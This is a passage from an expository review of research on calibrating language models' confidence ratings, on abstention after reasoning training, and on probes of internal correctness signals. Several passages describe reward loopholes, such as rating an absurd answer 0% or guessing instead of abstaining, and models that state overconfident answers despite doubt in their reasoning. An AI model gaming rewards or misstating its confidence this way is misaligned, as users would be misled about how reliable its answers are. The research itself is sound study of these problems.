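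Damani and colleagues tested confidence ratings more directly. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, and rewarded it only for right answers to HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked for confidence ratings only afterwards. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.50.

The remaining ECE of 0.37 equals the model's error rate, which suggests that the model rated every answer 100%, as the same match did in Leng and colleagues' object-counting test. ECE also equals the error rate on six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. If the base model's ratings were too high throughout, they averaged about 93%. Training on checked answers therefore did not create the overconfidence, but it apparently removed what little variation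 the ratings had. Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the researchers asked the two models for their ratings in different ways.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that training on checked answers makes models overconfident in wrong answers. The effect is not universal, since the reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' preregistered study estimated their chances of success more accurately than the chat models did.

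### Abstention after reasoning training

If right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, models trained for reasoning should abstain less than ordinary assistants. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the context before the final question. They counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstentions if the model avoided answering directly, so the benchmark partly measures wording.

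Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the assistants they were built from, even in mathematics and science, which they had been trained on. Letting a model reason for longer generally made it more accurate on reasoning tasks but worse at abstaining. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definitive final answer. Using a larger model didn't help either, as abstention barely differed between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

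These two reasoning models learned mainly by imitating another model's written reasoning, so they are indirect evidence about rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Post-training as a whole raised abstention on most kinds of question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on checked answers, lowered it. This drop is expected if grading discourages abstention, since the problems in such training normally have an answer and abstaining never earns a point.

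A language model decided which responses counted as abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The questions also differ from those in SimpleQA. A model could be good at recognising that a dog's weight is missing but poor at recognising that it has forgotten a date, or the reverse.

Later work supports this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The models tended to do worse on the unanswerable ones, while reasoning for at least as long. The paper attributes the gap to reasoning training, based on a comparison with the models' instruction-tuned versions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to say so.

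### Rewarding an accurate rating

If the reward causes the problem, a different reward should reduce it. Damani and colleagues had the model give an answer and then a rating *q* between 0 and 1, and subtracted the squared error of the rating from the point for a right answer:

$$\text{reward} = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward simplifies to

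$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so a model scores highest on average by stating its true probability of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right about Tanzania's capital scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, 0.24 if it states 95%, and 0.20 if it states 100%.

Squaring the distance between rating and outcome penalizes large errors heavily enough that a model can't improve its average score by overstating its confidence. If the penalty were just the distance, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by stating 60% and 0.40 by stating 100%, so it would do best to claim certainty whenever its chance was above one half.

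If the reward were the Brier term alone, with no point for a right answer, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and rating it 0%. In the combined reward, an honestly rated answer earns *p*² on average, so a more probable answer always earns more. The logarithmic score is another common way to make the true probability the best rating, but it fails here because its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.07 on average even with an honest rating, while a deliberately wrong answer rated 0% would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions for avoiding such loopholes.

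Even the combined reward encourages guessing. If the grader treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer with a rating of 0%, that response earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right and a rating of 10% earns 0.01 on average. The model therefore scores better by guessing and giving the guess a low rating, which helps users only if they see the rating.

Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To vary how much evidence was missing, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. The table compares the two rewards with a second network trained separately to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

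| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus second network | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier term improved both calibration and discrimination, with almost no loss of accuracy. The better discrimination shows that the model learned to do more than state its average success rate. The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training, though confidence ratings there still differed from accuracy by an average of 21 points. On those tasks, the model's ratings for contradictory answers to the same question also added up to more than 100%.

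The researchers also prompted the Brier-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a rating, which could have caused the improvement. But without that step, the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, while the model with the ordinary reward had an ECE of 0.34 even with the step added, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, the Brier term lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67. A version first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis reached an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

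Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training, because adjustments that improve one can harm the other. They separate the two objectives and report about the same accuracy as ordinary training, with better calibration. Their argument is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns where the reward is highest rather than how training gets there.

### Training the rating alone

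Reinforcement learning adjusts a rating indirectly, by sampling one and rewarding it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the squared error to every possible rating at once. After the model has answered, they read off the probability $a_i$ that it gives to each rating from 0% to 100%, and minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} a_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

A model that puts most of its probability on a confidence rating of 99% after a wrong answer has a loss near 1, and can reduce it by moving probability to lower ratings. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the rating nearest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer, not a target confidence.

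Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others, which cover school mathematics, trivia, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. The last two columns show averages over the four datasets not used in training.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before | After | ECE on unseen datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
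| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

Training improved calibration on every unseen dataset, but unevenly. Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia fell from 0.190 to 0.039, while Qwen's on school mathematics fell only from 0.131 to 0.130. Asking the untrained Llama model three times and averaging its ratings barely changed its ECE. The models could evidently learn to give better ratings from right-or-wrong labels alone, which is evidence that they have some information about their own errors.

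Ratings remain coarse even after such training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming tasks, ratings clustered on a few values that right and wrong answers shared, including in models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward or Ma and colleagues' method. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that ratings vary between answers with the same meaning. It proposes dropping the ratings and instead rewarding agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones. That would make repeated sampling more informative, but a user would see no more doubt in a single reply than before.

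Li and colleagues also tested whether training models to express confidence in numbers carries over to words. They asked the trained models to label their confidence "high", "medium" or "low", which they had not been trained to do. The labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than labels from untrained models or from models trained with two rival methods, though slightly less well than the numbers did. Because the prompt asked for a label, the test doesn't show whether the models would write "I think" unprompted.

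## What probes reveal about internal signals of correctness

The models that Li and colleagues trained apparently had some information about their errors that their usual ratings did not reflect. Researchers can use a probe to look for that information without training the model.

### How researchers build and check a probe

A probe turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability. In a toy example, a layer produces two activations, and the fitted weights are 0.8 and −0.5 with a constant of 0.1. An answer with activations 2 and 1 has a total of 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.2, which the logistic formula turns into a 77% chance of being right. Activations of −1 and 2 give a total of −1.7, which becomes a 15% chance.

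Each layer of Llama 3 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, and a probe with that many weights can match its training labels by coincidence. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on questions they didn't use to fit it. If the model attempted each question several times, they have to keep all attempts at the same question together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising the question.

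The researcher also chooses which layer and token to probe. Activations at the last token of the question depend only on the question, while those at the end of the answer also depend on what the model wrote. Trying hundreds of combinations and keeping the one that does best on the test questions would exaggerate the result, so the researcher should choose using a separate validation set. As a check, researchers also shuffle the right and wrong labels and refit the probe, which should bring its AUROC down to about 0.5.

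### Early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether an answer it had proposed was true, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. They also trained a predictor of whether the model would know the answer to a question. This predictor resembles a probe that uses only the question.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect false statements. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the signal of correctness was concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Dodoma" in "The capital is Dodoma". They also reported that a model may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. The signals generalised poorly across datasets, according to *Not One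 Belief* (2026), which reviews this work.

All three titles attribute knowledge to the model. A classifier's success directly shows only that a researcher can predict correctness from the model's activations. Much of the later work tests how far the stronger claim, that the model has this knowledge, holds.

### A forecaster with a good ranking and a poor scale

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* mainly studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. The model reads a question and usually some news articles, reasons in writing, and gives a short answer with a probability. The researchers fitted probes to predict whether its answers would turn out right, then tested them on 302 other questions with ten attempts each. The probe they chose combined layer 21 (of 36) activations from many tokens in the reasoning.

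| Test questions | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| From Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| From Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe was better calibrated on all three sets, but on the main set it ranked the answers no better than the model's own numbers did (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758).

The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. For example, when the model stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Replacing 75% with 44%, based on past forecasts, would correct this overconfidence without using the model's activations, and would barely change the AUROC.

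The researchers did not compare the probe with stated probabilities corrected in this way, so its lower ECE does not show that the activations contained information missing from the stated numbers. The probe also had an advantage, since the researchers appear to have chosen its layer and design using results on the same test questions.

Most of the probe's ranking ability came from the question. Probes that used only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, and adding the reasoning barely improved on that. All ten attempts at a question share the same prompt, so the prompt-only probes had to give every attempt the same score. Their scores could distinguish questions the model tended to get right from those it tended to get wrong, but not correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

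A test on a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, supports the same conclusion. The researchers made it answer without reasoning, measured how widely it spread its probability over the possible answers, and sorted the questions into thirds by this spread. With full reasoning, the model was right on 56% of the questions with the narrowest spread, 39% of the middle third and 13% of those with the widest. The questions also ranked in nearly the same order by stated confidence with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90).

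The researchers also removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The researchers therefore describe their probes as lie detectors for written reasoning. But the test shows that the probe follows changes in the forecast, whether or not they make the forecast more accurate. It also suggests that the probe and the stated number depend on much of the same information.

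The researchers conclude that "overconfidence is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". This model's self-reports were wrong mostly in scale.

### Probes that also rank better

The same study found a larger gap in two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. For these models, the researchers used a validation set to choose the layer and probe design.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
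|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Some of the reasoning included a draft answer or probability, which the probe might have picked up. Without those attempts, the probe for GLM-4.5-Air still had an AUROC 0.110 higher than the stated probabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.069 to 0.149. The advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash shrank to 0.055, and its interval included zero. So GLM-4.5-Air's activations contained information about correctness that a simple correction of its stated probabilities could not recover.

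Training may explain why Eternis-Forecaster's own probabilities did better. The model had been trained on this kind of question, and its prompt specified a higher reward for more accurate probabilities.

A probe has the most room to improve on a model's stated confidence when the ratings hardly vary. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven small models and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and two of the models never gave a rating below 50. The AUROC of the ratings ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

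Unlike Cacioli, Kale (2026) fitted probes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares them with ratings from five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which answered questions from nine datasets and then rated their answers. The table shows how much better the best probes did than the ratings on questions not used to fit the probes.

| Subject | Gain in AUROC | Reduction in ECE |
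|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Logic and common sense | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The probes ranked answers better than the models' ratings did in every subject, but they were still far from reliable. In mathematics, the ratings had an average AUROC of 0.62, so a gain of 0.07 still leaves many wrong answers ranked above right ones. Probes fitted before the model answered outperformed the ratings it gave at that point by similar AUROC margins of 0.11, 0.05 and 0.09.

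Probes did much better on competition mathematics in another experiment from the forecasting study. The researchers fitted a probe to Qwen3-8B's activations on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on problems from American competitions. Without access to the final answer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the model's token probabilities. The researchers then trained a copy of the model with Ma and colleagues' method for improving ratings. The probe for this copy reached 0.929, and the copy's token probabilities reached 0.865. After a correction fitted to other data, the copy's ratings were slightly better calibrated than the probe (ECE of 0.125 against 0.143).

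### Information that has already reached the output

A probe can outperform a model's answers even when the model's output probabilities contain the information needed to answer correctly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) showed this with a logic task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked several models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, to be answered YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning.

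The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time. But a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on types of argument the probe had not been fitted on. This looks like knowledge that does not appear in the model's answers.

Before a model picks a word, it gives every token a score, which it then converts to a probability. Villuri and colleagues took the difference between the scores for the two answers:

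$$m = \text{score(YES)} - \text{score(NO)}$$

If the model has to pick one of the two words, it says YES whenever *m* is above zero. In the smallest model, *m* was always above zero, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9, a value fitted to other types of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it moved the scores back around zero.

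| Model | Right, own reply | AUROC of *m* | AUROC of the probe | Right, new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

In the two larger models, the probe added only about 0.01 beyond the output scores. The 8B model's own replies were less accurate mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

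The task differs from rating one's own answer, and the arguments are artificial. But the smallest model's error resembles Eternis-Forecaster's. In both, the outputs ranked the cases usefully, but their values were too high or too low overall. The model's bias towards YES also appeared before post-training, so preference training did not create it.

Probes do not always find a signal. On a second task, models had to check where an ant ended up after a series of moves on a grid. When the path was too long for the smallest model to follow, the output scores had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe had one of 0.58.

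### Difficulty and wording

A probe that outperforms both ratings and output scores may still have learned only which questions are hard. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They gave the questions to a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier took no input from Llama. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

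One reason is that a model may be strong in one subject and weak in another, so a probe can predict many of its errors by recognising the subject. Question format matters too, because a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by guessing. Faulty answer keys also help, because a probe can score well by recognising the kinds of question they affect. For example, one dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that names another field he worked in is marked wrong.

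Seo and colleagues reduced these shortcuts in four datasets. They removed two-choice questions, such as yes-or-no questions, from two datasets and used different subjects for training and testing in three. The table shows results for three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Question text alone | Probe on Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, separate subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
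| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, separate subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |
| HotpotQA, no yes-or-no questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |

On the original ParaRel, a small encoder given only the question text could achieve most of the probe's apparent success. With separate subjects, the probe's score fell sharply, but its lead over the encoder grew. On Explain, which asks for long answers, both the score and the lead fell. The researchers attribute the lead to the model's awareness of its own knowledge, but awareness may account for only part of it, because a large model's activations could also represent the question better than a small encoder does.

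On ParaRel with separate subjects, a simpler signal did better than the probe. When the researchers told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens, the AUROC was 0.731.

A weak comparison can make a probe look better than it is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests, using only activations recorded before the model wrote anything. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone reached 0.657. But length is only one sign of difficulty, and a classifier that used the full text of each task, as Seo and colleagues' does, might come much closer to the probe's score.

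The wording of an answer can also indicate whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions of arguments, then predicted which ones were right. For the 4B model, a probe had an AUROC of 0.818 on new types of argument, while a predictor using ten visible features, such as length and completeness, had 0.947. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could easily spot many errors.

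Even in the YES-or-NO task, a probe reached 0.817 with only the conclusion, compared with 0.962 with the full text, because some false conclusions sounded implausible on their own. When a false conclusion used the same words as the true one in different roles, the probe fell to 0.592 without the premises but stayed at 0.915 with them, so at least in those cases the activations reflected the argument itself.

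### Recall and truth

When a model answers a factual question, a probe may detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mostly reflect this recall. For example, a model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it recalls a strong association between the two names. The same model may also wrongly say that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, but this answer doesn't come from recall, because the model has learned nothing about her.

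The researchers had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 factual sentences. To find out whether an error came from recall, they blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the subject's name to the last token of the prompt. They counted the error as recall-driven if this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average right answer.

They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The cells show AUROC.

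| Signal | Llama, recall-driven errors | Llama, other errors | Mistral, recall-driven errors | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page detected errors without recall almost as well as some of the probes did. For recall-driven errors, page visits and answer probability were no better than chance. Recall-driven errors are like the one wrong answer with high agreement in the 20-question example.

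Training Llama to refuse had the same limitation. After the researchers trained it to refuse questions that led to errors made without recall, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on questions that led to recall-driven errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Cheang and colleagues selected the recall-driven errors because they resemble right answers in one respect, so it is not surprising that a probe has trouble telling the two apart. They acknowledge this for their attention results, and point to other measurements that show the same resemblance but that they did not use to sort the errors, such as the size of the activations at the subject's name.

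Recall-driven errors were also a minority. They made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which people probably ask about more often. The best probe scored 0.69 on recall-driven errors, while the answer's probability scored 0.49. Activations therefore contain some information about truth beyond the strength of recall, but too little to rely on. The experiments covered short factual completions in two small models and did not include ratings.

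### Transfer to new subjects and tasks

A probe that finds a general signal of correctness should work on kinds of questions it was not fitted to. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia questions. The probes used activations from before the model answered. They also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, better than the models' own stated predictions did. When a model replied "I don't know", the probe's score was usually low.

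*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but generally failed on new kinds of task. Most pairs of probes also had weights that pointed in clearly different directions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested five models across six domains and likewise reports that signals of error differ by domain.

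Cheang and colleagues' explanation fits both the successes and the failures, because a signal of recall would help with any factual question but would be of little use for judging whether a calculation is right. The transfer between trivia datasets is therefore good evidence that the probes don't rely on a quirk of one dataset, but weaker evidence that they detect a general signal of truth. Probes can also transfer within mathematics, as the forecasting researchers' probe did from one set of problems to harder ones.

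Probes can transfer when only the prompt changes. *HACK* (2025) used several kinds of prompt to induce errors on questions whose answers the model knew. Probes fitted to one kind of prompt lost less than five percentage points on the others.

A linear probe can miss information that is present in a model's activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicted the success of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, with an AUROC of only 0.64 when the model reasoned at length. A small neural network given the same activations reached 0.76.

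### What would count as self-knowledge

Self-knowledge here means information about the model's own chance of error that an outsider could not get from the question and answer. To be evidence of it, a probe should predict errors on new subjects better than three alternatives:

- a classifier that has the full text of the question and, if the probe uses the answer, the answer too;
- the model's own output probabilities and ratings, after a correction fitted to past results;
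- a probe on a different model that reads the same text.

Probes sometimes perform only slightly better than classifiers that use text features. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes on a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.778 for a text-based classifier. Adding the probe scores to that classifier raised its AUROC by 0.037, so the activations added some information to the text features, but far less than the 0.814 alone suggests.

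A probe can detect errors that its own model did not make. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) fitted probes to several models and tested them while each model read text generated by the others. The probes still found many of the invented names and facts, and those on larger models did best. The model reading the text has no access to the activations of the model that generated it, so it may recognise a false claim from its own knowledge.

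*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether the signal reflects the answering model's own knowledge or only the question. One model answers the questions, and researchers try to predict its errors from its own activations and then from those of another model that has only read the questions. If both predictions are equally good, the signal may reflect only the question. But models trained on similar text tend to know the same facts, so both sets of activations could predict the errors even if each reflected its own model's knowledge. The test is therefore more informative on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. *HACK* found some sign of a model-specific signal, as probes fitted to a model's own errors detected them better than probes fitted to a general dataset.

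Comparing two answers by one model to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the score

$$s(A, B) = w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the two answers. Anything that the answers share, including the subject and difficulty of the question, cancels out. To score well, the probe has to find a difference between a successful attempt and a failed one. The prompt-only probes in the forecasting study could not have passed this test, because they gave all attempts at a question the same score.

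A probe could pass all these tests and still detect something the network never uses. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes accurately detected when a model was working from a corrupted intermediate result, but the model's stated confidence did not follow that signal. It behaved more like a check on whether the final answer looked plausible. This is consistent with the nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*.

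## How the network produces confidence ratings and assertive wording

Researchers change a network's activations and observe the output to test whether its internal signals of correctness affect its confidence ratings and wording. They have studied ratings this way more than wording, because a number is easier to score than a sentence.

### When the network works out a rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two possibilities. A network might compute its confidence from the question and answer only when it is prompted for a rating. Or it might assess each answer as soon as the answer is complete, and retrieve that assessment if it is later prompted for one.

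Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. It answered trivia questions in a few words and then chose from a list of confidence classes, without writing out any reasoning. It read the text in a fixed order: the question, the answer, a newline, the rating instructions, and a final colon, after which it wrote the rating.

In this kind of network, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at the newline therefore can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes later. If changing those activations changes the rating, the network had probably begun to assess its answer before the request appeared.

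The researchers began with steering. For each layer and token position, they found a direction that separated high-rating trials from low-rating ones, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations. Steering at the newline moved the ratings up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also moved them, but most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect.

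Next they copied activations from one run of the network into another, a method called patching. In trials with high ratings, they replaced the answer's activations with an average over other answers, which removed the information about what the answer was. The ratings fell to the lowest class. Then they restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the newline recovered part of the original rating, with the best recovery at layer 25, while restoring the token after it recovered nothing. Restoring the colon in a late layer recovered nearly everything, which is unsurprising because the network computes the rating directly from those activations.

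Kumaran and colleagues swapped the newline's activations between trials with different questions to test whether steering and patching there work only by changing which answer the network represents. A high rating fell when its trial received activations from a trial with a low rating, and a low rating rose after the reverse swap. Swaps between trials with similar ratings had less effect. The newline's activations thus carry information about confidence that applies to other questions and answers.

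To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens across 12 layers at a time. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. The table shows the share of ratings that changed, at the layers where blocking had the greatest effect.

| Blocked route | Ratings changed | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | about 10% | no clear peak |
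| From the token after the newline to the final colon (control) | about 10% | no clear peak |
| From the newline to the final colon | about 21% | 30–36 |
| From the answer to the newline | about 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. Little seems to reach the colon directly from the question or the answer. But each of these blocks left roughly four fifths of the ratings unchanged, so this route is probably one of several. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the step from newline to colon had no effect. The researchers suggest that with this prompt the information travels through the instructions, which contain more than a hundred tokens.

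The newline played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and exam questions. Results were similar for Magistral Small, a reasoning model, except that overwriting the newline's activations had little effect because tokens throughout the reasoning trace carried the same information.

### What the assessment contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored assessment is just a copy of the answer's token probabilities by comparing how well different measurements predicted the ratings. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variation in ratings, while the newline's activations at layer 40 explained 38.0%. Elsewhere the paper gives about 75% for the newline, so the exact share is uncertain, but both figures are well above 10%.

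The researchers also steered the network by changing the activations just before the answer, which determine its first word. If the confidence rating only repeated how probable the answer was, this should have affected the rating, but it did not. They conclude that the network separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

The 38% is a share of the variation in ratings, and some of it may come from factors unrelated to whether the answer is right, such as the subject of the question. It therefore does not show that the evaluation is more accurate than the probabilities. Gemma's ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that a measure based on the model's output probabilities separates right from wrong answers substantially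 better than ratings do.

An AUROC of 0.71 is still far above chance, so Gemma's ratings depend on something related to correctness, even if they predict it less well than a simple average of probabilities would.

### Perpendicular directions

This seems to conflict with Miao and Ungar's finding that accuracy and stated confidence lie in nearly perpendicular directions. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, they studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using three kinds of prompt. One asked only for an answer. Another asked the model to rate how likely it was to solve the problem, without solving it. The third asked for both.

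Researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and recorded the share that were right. They fitted a probe to activations from the answer-only prompt, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with this share in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. A separate probe, fitted to activations from the rating-only prompt, predicted the model's stated confidence rating. On test questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in the share of right answers, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in the stated ratings.

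To compare the probes, Miao and Ungar measured the angle between their weights, *a* for accuracy and *c* for stated confidence:

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{a \cdot c}{\|a\| \, \|c\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence faithfully but does not use it when it writes the rating.

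Perpendicular weights don't show that the two quantities are unrelated. Suppose a network has only two activations, and the accuracy probe reads one while the confidence probe reads the other. The weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. But if the two activations have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, the outputs of the two probes also have a correlation of 0.8. In general, the correlation between the outputs is

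$$\text{correlation} = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, c}{\sqrt{(a^\top \Sigma\, a)(c^\top \Sigma\, c)}}$$

where Σ describes how the activations vary together. This equals the cosine only if the activations are uncorrelated and vary by equal amounts. A real network has thousands of activations at each token, many of which overlap in what they represent, so two probes can draw the same information from different places.

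Any two unrelated directions are also likely to have a low cosine. In Llama 3 8B, where each layer has 4,096 activations, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The result therefore shows that the two probes rely on different weights, but it provides little evidence about whether accurate answers receive higher ratings.

Miao and Ungar acknowledge that two fitted sets of weights can be perpendicular even when the underlying information overlaps. In an appendix, they compare ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The average angle between the sets was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets. This makes a shared direction less likely, but the method still compares weights. A more direct test would apply both probes to the same questions and correlate their outputs.

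The angle also depends heavily on whether the directions come from probe weights or average activations. For the second method, the researchers subtracted the average activation for questions with low ratings from the average for questions with high ratings, then did the same for low and high accuracy. Under the rating-only prompt, these two directions had a cosine of +0.26 at layer 21. Under the prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine was negative, reaching −0.63 at layer 15.

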